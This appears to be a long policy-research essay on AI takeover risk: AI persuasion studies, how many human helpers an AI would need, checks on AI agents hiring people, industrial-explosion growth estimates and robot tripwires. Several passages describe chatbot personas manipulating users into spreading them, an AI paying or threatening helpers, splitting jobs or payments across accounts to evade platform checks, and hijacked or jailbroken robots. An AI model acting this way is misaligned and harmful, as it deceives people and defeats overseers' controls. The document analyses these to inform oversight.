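OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which would be about 560,000 people out of 800 million. Few of them would do what James did, and many would be too unwell to carry out a complicated job. People can also act for an AI without being psychotic. Adele Lopez's post *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes chatbot personas that persuaded users to promote the personas' interests, including by helping to "awaken" more of them, and reports that most of these users were not psychotic. In a comment,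 Lopez suggested that many of them were moved partly by an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged. This is one observer's reading of online posts, so it is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is.

Controlled studies have also looked at attachment to AI. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes research at the UK AI Security Institute in which people wanted more AI companionship over time but enjoyed it less.

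### Persuading people to part with money

The best evidence on whether AI can persuade mentally healthy people comes from a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others, first released in June 2026 (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Participants discussed a British policy question by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

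A further experiment tested whether AI could get people to act. Participants talked to an AI or to a professional fundraiser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more and those who talked to a fundraiser about 7 pence more, a difference of nearly 15 pence. In the June version of the study, the difference was about 11 pence, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*.

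Much of the advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI speaking through an earpiece might lose some of its advantage for the same reason. But false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and listeners mostly couldn't tell which were which.

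Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a far smaller sacrifice than helping an AI break the law. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered participants a new choice about four and a half months later. A short-lived effect is enough for a one-off errand, but a conspiracy lasting years would need continued contact, which would give other people more chances to notice. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI has to reach people before it can persuade them, and that getting someone to chat by text for 14 minutes is hard outside a paid study.

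### Tens of millions of people, or a few hundred

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She thinks that once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of "coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough for an AI takeover.

Cotra asked Lee whether millions of robots could do most of the work while only thousands of people filled the gaps, and he said no. He argued that someone is needed at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there gets stuck, and someone else to climb a telephone pole or crawl under a building to connect a cable. Such jobs are too scattered for a group living in one place to do them all. He is unsure whether the number of people needed would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions, but he is confident it would be more than thousands.

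Lee also argued that an AI needing only a thousand human bodies could instead use unreliable robots and keep replacing them. If he is right, there may hardly be a stage at which an AI needs a thousand people, because by then it could do without any. Overseers would then be unable to rely on that stage as a final warning.

The number of human helpers an AI needs matters partly because large groups are hard to recruit. If one person in a thousand would knowingly help an AI against other people, finding a thousand helpers would take a pool of a million people. Finding ten million would take a pool of ten billion, which is more than the world's population.

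Large groups also find it hard to keep a secret. If each of n people has an independent chance p of reporting what is going on, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows.

| People involved | Chance of silence if 1 in 1,000 would report | Chance of silence if 1 in 1,000,000 would report |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99% |
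| 10 million | Practically zero | 0.005% |

The second column of percentages is closer to a job divided among people who hardly ever see anything worth reporting. Ten thousand such workers would probably stay silent, so a large workforce offers much less protection if its members do not know what they are working on.

An AI also would not need to recruit most of the people it depends on. Power station staff and miners already do the work it needs and would keep doing it for their wages. Because there are so many of these workers, their ability to refuse work gives people bargaining power against an AI, but only if the workers know that something is wrong and act together. If an AI needed only a few hundred people, it could pay or threaten them, and a refusal by everyone else would achieve nothing. Relatedly, Clark treats progress towards self-sufficient AI as a measure of people's declining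 leverage.

### Checks on whoever gives the orders

RentAHuman has had more ways to check workers than employers. In February, worker profiles could carry identity badges, and 241 of the 779 tasks in YeckehZaare's sample included a request for workers to prove who they were. The labels for employers were far less useful. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of 303 listings described the employer as human, including all 99 that had come through software channels. The site's account codes recorded which channel each listing had used, so the site could have shown workers the channel with almost no effort.

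A stricter rule would require a named, verified person to take responsibility for every AI agent that hires people, much as DNA suppliers verify their customers. This would deter fraud and give investigators a starting point. It would be less effective against an AI that already works for a respectable company and places orders in the company's name.

Screening the listings would also help. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after reading the listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The rules catch crude requests, such as one for a hundred email accounts, but would miss a harmless errand that was part of a larger harmful scheme.

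The site already holds an employer's money until the task is done, though employers can close a task without paying anyone. Mehta and Deshkumar want to stop this by locking the money until the employer pays or formally rejects the work. This lock would protect workers more than the public. A platform or bank could limit what an agent does unsupervised by capping the agent's spending and requiring a person to approve anything above the cap. The cap would have to cover all of the agent's accounts, or the agent could split a large project into small payments across them.

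JURIST argues that the law is not ready for this kind of hiring, but some existing law is relevant. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems so that people dealing directly with them know they are AI, unless this is obvious. This probably covers an agent that messages a worker, but it is less clear whether it covers one that only posts a job listing. Mehta and Deshkumar propose requiring platforms to disclose whether an employer is an AI agent. Knowing this might make workers more careful, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Workers would also need to know who the agent is acting for and what the job is for.

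Whistleblower protections mainly cover people closer to the technology. A California law passed in 2025 protects certain employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't cover someone hired for an afternoon to deliver a parcel. Such a person would also need somewhere to report to. Allan Brooks, whose story brought James out of his delusion, had contacted the American and Canadian authorities about a security threat that ChatGPT had invented, and nobody responded. An office that took reports about AI employers would receive many mistaken reports like his and would have to separate them from the real ones.

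The hiring platform can notice a job split among several workers more easily than any one of them can, because it can see all the orders from one account. It could look for combinations of orders that make no sense as separate errands and pass them to investigators. An agent could evade this check by using several accounts or platforms, unless the platforms verified the person behind each account and compared their records.

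## How fast an economy of machines could grow without human labour

Forethought roughly estimates that human workers directed by AI might raise physical output about tenfold, but the supply of workers would then limit growth. Robots that could do all physical work, including building more robots, would remove this limit. Their output could go into new factories, which would make still more robots and factories. Very fast growth of this kind is called an industrial explosion. Forethought expects a faster explosion to make an AI takeover possible sooner, because many routes to takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure.

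Two estimates put the doubling time of a machine economy without human labour at about a year. Physical output now takes decades to double. Neither estimate predicts when robots will be good enough, and the more detailed one finds that an economy like today's would need several years to reorganise before it could grow that fast.

### Dividing capital by output

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's main estimate for Forethought starts from a simple ratio. If a factory worth $1 billion makes $1 billion worth of new factory each year, it can copy itself in a year. For American manufacturing in 2022, they compare $5.4 trillion of physical capital with $2.6 trillion of value added, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. (Their note prints both figures in billions, which is a slip. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* data put manufacturing value added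 at $2.68 trillion that year. The Bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* shows $33.7 trillion for all private non-residential assets, so manufacturing's 5.4 must be trillions too.)

- Simple division: 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years
- Continuous reinvestment: ln 2 ÷ (2.6 ÷ 5.4) = 0.693 ÷ 0.481 ≈ 1.4 years

Simple division overstates the time manufacturers would take to produce as much capital as they already have, because it assumes that the new factories stand idle until the last one is finished. If each factory starts work as soon as it is finished, capital grows at a continuous rate of 48% a year and doubles in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wore out each year, the rate would fall to 38% and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years.

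Davidson and Hadshar start with a doubling time of two years and adjust it. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time a little. The ratio also ignores labour, which makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital. Robots would probably cost less, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain from robots running the factories day and night to more than make up for that cost. They also suppose that very capable AI managers could get two to four times as much output from the same equipment. That would cut two years to between six months and a year, and they settle on "roughly 1 year or less".

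Nearly all of the reduction in doubling time comes from the assumption about AI managers, which is also the least certain. Without it, the doubling time stays near two years, about as fast as solar panels, smartphones and electric cars multiplied when demand was strong. The note's own appendix ends by suggesting "a few years" for the first doublings.

### How soon a robot pays for itself

As a check, Davidson and Hadshar ask how long a humanoid would take to earn the cost of building another one.

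- An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
- A robot works three times the hours and, with expert control, might do twice as much in each: $40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year.
- A humanoid costs roughly $100,000 to make, so it pays for itself in 100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

A five-month doubling time is too short, because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, which manufacturers might spread over ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, each new factory has to recover its cost in one year, so the factory cost in each robot is ten times as high. Builders would also have to finish factories in weeks instead of the year or two they now need. Both problems become manageable at a doubling time of around two years, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one to two years. They then shorten it to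 about a year, reasoning that AI would do the work of the engineers and managers, whose pay might be half the cost of a robot.

They are right to put less weight on this method than on the capital ratio. It values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if hundreds of millions of robots competed for the same jobs. Like the capital ratio, it also leaves out most of the supply chain. Factories need electricity and ore, but manufacturing's $5.4 trillion excludes the power stations and mines that provide them.

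### An economy with two industries

Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of per cent. Military planners then used the tables to study how fast industry could rearm. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

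An economy with two industries, and machines that never wear out, shows how this works:

- One machine in a steel mill makes 4 tonnes of steel a year.
- One machine in a machine factory makes 1 new machine a year, from 2 tonnes of steel.

Each machine in the factory uses half the steel that one machine in the mill produces, so the economy grows fastest with twice as many machines in the factory as in the mill. If it has 150 machines, 100 should make machines and 50 should make steel. The mill then produces 200 tonnes a year, exactly enough for 100 new machines, and the stock grows by 100 ÷ 150 = 67% a year. If new machines start work immediately, the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.667 ≈ 1.04 years. Any other split is slower. With 110 machines in the factory and 40 in the mill, for instance, the mill makes only enough steel for 80 new machines.

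The problem is the same for a real economy, even though it has hundreds of industries that all buy from one another and its equipment wears out. A computer searches for the mix of industries that lets them all grow at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible.

### Binder's results for 402 industries

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied von Neumann's method to the American economy. He used the government's 2017 tables, the latest available, which cover 402 industries. He assumed that AI could do all human work, using robots for physical tasks, but that production methods stayed as they were in 2017. He found that such an economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

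*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts, gives the detailed figures. Its model uses 398 of the industries and assumes a $30,000 robot that does the work of about four people because it hardly ever stops. The table gives doubling times in years, calculated from Binder's growth rates. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run around the clock |
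|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| About half of output consumed | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Even with construction delays, the economy doubles in well under two years. Binder writes that an economy consuming half its output would double every 20 months. At about the same level of consumption, the fuller model gives 2.2 years if plants run around the clock but stop for maintenance, and 1.2 years if they never stop. Binder expects robot factories to fall between the two. For an economy that still provides people with food, housing and holidays, a doubling time of about two years is probably a fairer summary of the model than one year.

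A robot at this price, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. The economy takes much longer than that to double because robots are a small part of what it has to copy. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output, machinery 17%, and construction nearly 20%.

Binder therefore plays down the cost of robots, claiming that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. But in his own series, such an increase lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years with plants running around the clock, and from 1.2 to 2.1 years with plants running today's hours. Growth would still be very fast by historical standards, but the difference is large for anyone trying to keep up with it.

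The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would greatly raise growth even if people still did all the research.

### Starting from today's economy

The one-year figure applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy is far from that mix. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and machinery makes up only 1.1% of output.

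A bad mix of machines slows growth at first. Suppose the two-industry economy begins with 120 machines in the mill and only 30 in the factory, because most of its steel used to go into consumer goods. In the first year it can make 30 new machines, so the stock grows by 20%. If all the new machines go to the factory, growth rises to 33% in the second year and 50% in the third. By the end of that year the factory has 240 machines and the mill 120, which is the ideal ratio, so the economy grows at the full 67% from the fourth year.

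Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the same transition in the United States, using 71 broader sectors and requiring that nobody's consumption fall below its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important sectors, because they are already large, which leaves less to redirect towards them, and because power stations require a lot of capital. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything else needs energy.

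| Assumptions | Years until utilities double | Years until they quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| Today's plant hours, no delays | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Around the clock, no delays | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Around the clock, half-year delays, half of output reinvested | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Around the clock, one-year delays, half of output reinvested | 5.8 | 8.4 |

Binder's central estimate is about four years for the first doubling and two for the second. The number of robots would grow from almost none to around 20 million by the fourth year, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth.

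Four years looks optimistic for electricity. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that large power transformers now take two to four years to arrive, and that high-voltage lines routinely take seven to ten years or more, largely because of permits, environmental reviews and lawsuits. Binder assumes average delays of half a year or less. He argues that long waits for equipment such as transformers reflect queues of orders rather than the time it takes to make them. This is fair, and his model does limit each sector to its existing capacity. But the model has only 71 sectors, so the figures for electrical equipment in general would hide a shortage of transformers.

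Advanced chips could be a similar blind spot. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought it very plausible that chip production would be the main bottleneck, regardless of spending. Binder answered that chips are too small a share of the economy's capital to slow growth much, but said he had not investigated in detail and might be missing a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector. TSMC's first Arizona plant took four and a half years from announcement to volume production, so chips could easily slow the first doubling even if they did not slow later growth.

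### If one task in twenty still needs a person

Every figure so far assumes that machines can do every task. Binder answers doubters by supposing that people must still do one task in 20. Automation would free them from the other 19, so they could spend all their time on the one that remains. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and Binder expects that somebody would have automated the remaining tasks by then.

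If a share h of the work needs people, output can grow by a factor of 1/h. If automation stalled at 95 to 99% of each job, as Lee expects for many jobs, output could still grow 20 to 100 times. So something close to an industrial explosion could happen even if Lee is right about robots.

The weak point is the assumption that people can move to wherever the remaining tasks are. A former accountant in Ohio can do little about Lee's jammed machine in Chile, at least until someone has trained and moved her. If the remaining work is scattered and urgent, machines will often stand idle until a person arrives, and growth will slow long before it reaches 20-fold.

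The economists Jones and Tonetti show how much such "weak links" can matter. They calculate that 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even if machines had kept getting better at the tasks they already did. This is evidence against expecting better machines alone to keep growth going while a fixed set of tasks stays with people. It also shows how large the gains can be when machines take over new tasks, as Binder expects them to keep doing.

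By Binder's arithmetic, an economy that still needed people for one task in 20 could grow many times over before it became self-sufficient, though it would stop if they all walked out. Dependence on people could therefore last well into an industrial explosion, and an overseer could not assume that growth would stay slow just because workers were still necessary.

Repair is the most likely of these leftover tasks. The model includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, using American data in which most equipment loses 10 to 20% of its value a year. Today's humanoid robots wear out much faster, and their hands last only a month or two in warehouse work. They could still be worth the money, because a $30,000 robot that lasted only three months would cost $120,000 a year and replace work costing about $260,000. But if robots can't fit the new hands themselves, repairs will use up the people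 who are counted as freed by automation in Binder's calculation.

### Metals, oil and sunlight

Raw materials would slow growth only slightly at first. Mining is only about 1% of American output, so its costs can rise a lot without slowing the rest of the economy much. Copper is among the metals most at risk. The average ore mined has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5%, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that it would fall to 0.15% in an economy ten times as large. Mining a tonne of copper would then take about 3.3 times as much equipment. Over the first few doublings of the economy, the combined effect of all metals would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Aluminium, which is practically unlimited, could replace copper in most electrical uses, though the parts would be bulkier.

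Oil is the exception, because building enough capital for a fourfold larger economy would use up most of what remains. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Binder's model gives a doubling time of about 1.4 years for an economy run on nuclear power and 1.5 years for one run on solar panels, before any delays. The solar figure is too favourable because it allows for only four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that this was not nearly enough.

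### Rules and rivals

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider nine arguments, including regulation, against the idea that AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold. Binder accepts that rules will slow the build-up but doubts that they can stop it, because if one American state bans the robots, the factories will move to a neighbouring one. If the United States gives up the robots and China doesn't, China will soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both gave them up, they would have to stop every other country from going ahead, and the reward for doing so would keep growing.

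This argument is persuasive for an economy of machines that already exists. Early on, though, a permissive country would still have to get chips, gears and magnets from the few places that make most of them, and two governments acting together could make that very difficult. They could do much less once the country had its own factories for all of these parts, so regulation is strongest at the start, when there is the least visible reason to use it.

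Binder's numbers are also maximums, because they assume that the economy's owners want growth above nearly everything else. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, although Binder does give a reason to expect high investment. If two countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much after two years, so a government that feared its neighbour would have a strong reason to invest heavily.

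### Production without offices or driver's cabs

The model underestimates growth in some respects because it assumes 2017 methods. A mining company in 2017 paid for offices, payroll software, lunches and trucks with cabs, none of which a workforce of robots needs. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes these costs, and the doubling time with delays falls from about 12 months to about nine and a half. Binder is more confident about this correction than any other, and it is hard to dispute.

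His other corrections are shakier. One is to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine designed to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year. Another is to bring back older methods. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but used less capital per tonne of steel. With nearly free robot labour, the older mill could be the better bargain, though nobody has tried running one with robots. With all the corrections, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. This is a bold extrapolation, because he had to compare industries across seventy years in which many of their products changed radically.

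One of the corrections casts doubt on Forethought's estimate. Binder looked at how much manufacturers would gain if AI ran every plant as well as the best ones. The best tenth of plants get at least 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. But only about a third of the differences between plants comes from problems AI could fix, such as poor management, so the resulting gain in growth is modest. To raise output two to four times, as Forethought assumes they could, AI managers would have to be far better than any managers today. This is possible, but no comparable data support it.

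Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks specialised machines matter more than humanoids. Binder largely agrees. He uses humanoids in the model as a cautious assumption, because they could take over human jobs without any change to the workplace, but he expects most automation to look different. A self-driving truck makes more sense than a humanoid driving a truck, and a welding torch can be bolted directly to a robot arm instead of being held in a robot hand. Forethought also expects humanoids to be common at first and later to be replaced by machines better suited to their tasks.

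The type of robot makes little difference to the growth rate, since robots of any kind are a small part of the total. It matters more to anyone trying to monitor the build-up, because a country could automate most of its heavy industry with arms, cranes and driverless excavators while its count of humanoids stayed low.

### Learning curves and the later doublings

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as their total production grows, a pattern called a learning curve or experience curve. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times total production has to double before the cost halves. The estimates are about three doublings for the economy as a whole, 1 to 10 for chemicals, 2 to 10 for energy, and only 0.2 for computer chips. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates one doubling for robots but doesn't provide its raw data.

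If machines become half as expensive to make, the same output buys twice as many of them, and the growth rate doubles. Take a machine economy that starts with a doubling time of one year and halves its costs after every three doublings:

- The first three doublings take 12 months each, and output reaches 8 times its starting level after 3 years.
- The next three take 6 months each, and output reaches 64 times after 4.5 years.
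- The next three take 3 months each, and output reaches 512 times after 5.25 years.

The result depends heavily on the learning rate. Davidson and Hadshar think that halving the cost will take between one and five doublings. The economy grows 512-fold in two years if it takes one doubling, and in seven years if it takes five.

There are good reasons to expect the slower end. Cheaper robots alone would not speed up growth much, because the economy also has to copy its buildings, machine tools and power stations, and whichever of these improves most slowly limits growth. Davidson and Hadshar mention this as one of the big uncertainties. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that the rate at which the American economy could have copied itself, given free labour, has more than halved since 1947. Seventy years of progress went mostly into saving labour, often by using more capital. Companies with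 nearly free labour would have different priorities, but they would have almost no earlier work on saving capital to build on.

Construction time also limits how much learning can achieve. Binder uses a simple formula for an economy whose new capital takes L years to enter service:

g = r × e^(−gL)

Here r is the growth rate without any delay and g is the rate with it. In the two-industry economy, r is 0.67, and a half-year delay lengthens the doubling time from 12.5 months to 16. If learning made the machines eight times as productive, the doubling time would fall to about a month and a half without a delay, but only to about four months with the half-year delay. Growth can speed up beyond that only if builders also learn to finish factories sooner. Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about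 six weeks. To match them, an economy of machines would also have to finish new factories in days or weeks.

### The value of the early years

An industrial explosion gives governments the most time at the beginning. The War Production Board needed about 18 months to get a compulsory rationing system working. How much an economy grows during an 18-month delay depends on its doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months |
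|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.3 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times |
| 4 months | 23 times |

At the first of these speeds, the economy will have changed little in the 18 months a government takes to agree on a rule, but at the last, the rule will be out of date before it takes effect.

Electricity output would be a poor guide to when the transition had started, because it is the last of the important sectors to double. In Binder's transition model, machinery and metals double first, within months. By the time power output had doubled, there would be about 20 million robots, and the next doubling would take half as long. Orders for machine tools and industrial building sites would show the change years earlier.

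Restricting investment would delay the explosion less than one might expect. In Binder's simplified model of the transition, investors put a fixed share of the country's output into an automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13%, roughly all of today's investment in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Cutting investment by more than 99% therefore delays the doubling by only about seven years, because compound growth soon makes the starting sum unimportant. However, the model understates the delay from low investment, because it assumes that even a tiny automated sector can make everything it needs. In reality, the sector would have to buy chips from outside until it could afford to build its own chip plant. Controls on what it could buy would probably slow it more than limits on investment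 in it.

In the early years, voters might either support or oppose a slowdown. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, and he thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasts. Higher prices would give voters a reason to want a slowdown, but the jobs and the fear of falling behind a rival country would give them reasons not to. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival.

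## Proposals for physical tripwires and limits on robots

If machines could double an economy's output every year or two, governments would be wise to decide in advance when to step in. They could do this with tripwires, which are measurable events that set off a response, with both the event and the response agreed beforehand. AI companies have set tripwires for what their models can do, but nobody seems to have published one for the number of robots or any other physical quantity. RAND's proposals for robots, which are the most detailed, would limit what the machines can do and who can send them instructions. China has drafted rules that would give every new robot a registered number, and the resulting records could supply much of the data a physical tripwire needs.

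### From Bostrom's tests to if-then commitments

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tripwires in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as one of several ways to limit what an AI can do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the chapter, describes them as tests that developers run on an AI without its knowledge, shutting it down if it crosses a boundary. The tests could check its behaviour, its abilities or its contents. Developers might add a "honey pot", a tempting opportunity that only a dangerous system would take. The guide adds that tripwires only stall a dangerous AI, because after its developers shut it down, someone less careful might soon build another.

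Ten years later, Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) described tripwires as part of a commitment by AI developers. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay the model until it does. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and terrorists from stealing the model. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the commitment, because those who think it is far off expect to do little more than run tests. By 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published similar frameworks.

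Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, then proposed five criteria for choosing tripwires in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). A tripwire should correspond to a plausible threat, and the threat should be able to cause tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The safeguards should be hard enough to need preparation. Evaluators should be able to test for the capability, and it should be one that might emerge fairly soon.

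Karnofsky suggested six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, one for persuasion and one for automating AI research. An AI could do its part in all of these activities over the internet. He assumed a system that worked like a remote employee and left out tasks that depend on physical presence.

A tripwire for robots would meet most of his criteria. The damage could be very large, and governments would need a long time to prepare rules for factories. Tying the tripwire to a specific threat would be hardest, because nobody knows how many robots would be dangerous or what capabilities they would need.

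Karnofsky also wanted each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that evaluators could run in practice. For a weapons tripwire, the AI might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty. A physical equivalent might be to send everyone at a robot factory home for three months and see whether the factory kept making robots and repairing its own machines. This would be expensive, but inspectors could count the robots at the end, so the result would be easier to interpret than those of most model tests.

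### What a physical tripwire could measure

The simplest measure is the number of robots made or in use. Cotra and Lee would both track humanoid production, though neither has named a number that should cause alarm. Research firms already publish quarterly estimates for humanoids. Records for industrial robots go back further, and the consultancy Deloitte reports that sales have stayed at roughly 500,000 a year since 2021, so a sudden jump would be easy to notice.

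A count of humanoids alone would be easy to evade, since a company could put its robots on wheels. It would also miss other machines that could do most of the work in heavy industry. But a count of all robots would include hundreds of thousands of simple arms that weld the same joint all day. A sensible rule would probably count robots by what they can do, such as move around and handle unfamiliar objects. Inspectors would then have to test each model and retest it whenever its software changed.

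Orders for key parts could give an earlier warning. For example, gear makers order their grinding machines a year or more ahead. But a government would need legal power to see the sales records.

A tripwire for robot production would be more useful if it measured how much of the whole supply chain could keep running without people, and for how long, rather than whether a single factory runs without staff. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a plant near Mount Fuji where the Japanese company FANUC has used robots to assemble other robots around the clock since 2001. A tripwire for the first factory where robots build robots by themselves would therefore have gone off that year, when there was no danger because people still designed the robots, supplied the parts and kept the power on.

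That is close to Cotra's preferred measure, the number of people AI still needs, which she guesses is in the tens of millions today. Governments know roughly how many people work in power stations and chip factories, but payroll figures don't show which of those workers a robot could replace. To find out, somebody would have to go through the supply chain step by step, as Cotra has proposed.

The research note *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* invites researchers to apply for funding to study such questions, including when robots could operate at scale without human maintenance. It doesn't propose a threshold, but it warns that a robotic system capable of targeted attacks on world leaders might already be able to cause a catastrophe. Such a system might need only a few machines, in which case counting robots would give no warning of it.

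### Whether the alarm comes in time

Suppose the number of robots doubles every T months. An alarm goes off when there are A robots, and the danger begins at D robots. The number of doublings in between is log₂(D/A), the power to which 2 must be raised to give D/A. The alarm is in time only if

T × log₂(D/A) > reporting delay + response time

In an example with invented numbers, an alarm is set at 1 million robots and danger begins at 10 million. The robot population would double about 3.32 times (log₂ 10) between the two. If the figures come out a year late and the government then takes 18 months to act, as the War Production Board did with metals, the delay and response total 30 months.

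- With a 12-month doubling time, 12 × 3.32 ≈ 40 months, which is enough.
- With a 6-month doubling time, 6 × 3.32 ≈ 20 months, which is not.

The same formula also gives the highest level at which the alarm could go off and still leave 30 months.

| Doubling time | Time from 1 million to 10 million robots | Highest alarm level that leaves 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 40 months | 1.8 million |
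| 8 months | 27 months | 740,000 |
| 6 months | 20 months | 310,000 |
| 4 months | 13 months | 55,000 |

Humanoid shipments were doubling about every eight months in 2026. If that continued, the total would pass a million around mid-2029 and 10 million in the autumn of 2031, a few months before the government was ready. Binder thinks a machine economy might double in as little as four months. An overseer who planned for that rate and thought 10 million robots would be dangerous would want an alarm at 55,000. By Counterpoint's figures, companies shipped about that many humanoids from January 2025 through September 2026.

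A mistake about the growth rate is worse than a mistake about the danger level. If the true danger level were 5 million robots instead of 10 million, the overseer would lose only one doubling time, whereas an error in the growth rate affects every doubling. Growth could also speed up after the alarm was set. For example, if the number of robots doubled every 12 months until it reached 4 million and every six months after that, it would reach 10 million in 32 months instead of 40. It is therefore safer to base the alarm level on the shortest plausible doubling time.

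Faster reporting is the easiest improvement. If the figures arrived after one month instead of 12, the total delay would fall to 19 months, and the million-robot alarm would come just in time even if the number of robots doubled every six months. Governments could also respond faster by writing the rules and hiring the staff beforehand.

Setting the alarm threshold very low also has drawbacks. Most of today's humanoids perform, greet customers or collect data, and a government that closed factories because of them would give up a lot to prevent a remote danger. After one such false alarm, the public might ignore the next. A low threshold could instead trigger a light requirement, such as monthly reporting, with factory licences or a halt to new plants reserved for a higher threshold. Some AI companies already include a similar margin in their commitments, and the Carnegie Endowment calls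 this margin a buffer. Their safeguards apply once tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near, before it is clearly present.

### Hijacking robots that people already own

The timing rule assumes that the danger grows with the number of robots. But if someone hijacked robots already at work, the number under hostile control could rise from zero to millions without any factory building more.

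Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility for RAND in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*. They count cars, drones and household machines as robots, but they worry most about future robots that can move around, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Such robots might be "one software update or hack away" from obeying a hostile government or a misaligned AI. If many of them shared a flaw, one attacker could exploit it in all of them.

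Their main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks nearby. Other driverless vehicles block the highways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of American container shipping capacity. If robots had already taken over most repair work, people would depend on them much as AI now depends on people, and there might be too few trained people to restore services.

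Parts of this are already possible on a small scale. The security company Recorded Future (2026) reports that researchers have hijacked commercial robots over Bluetooth and made them infect other robots nearby. The company sells protection against such threats, but other work also finds that robots can be manipulated. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that robots controlled by language models inherit the models' weakness to jailbreaks, which are instructions that get them to ignore their safety rules. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory to study the safety of such robots, describe real-world trials in which text on posters and bags misled a robot.

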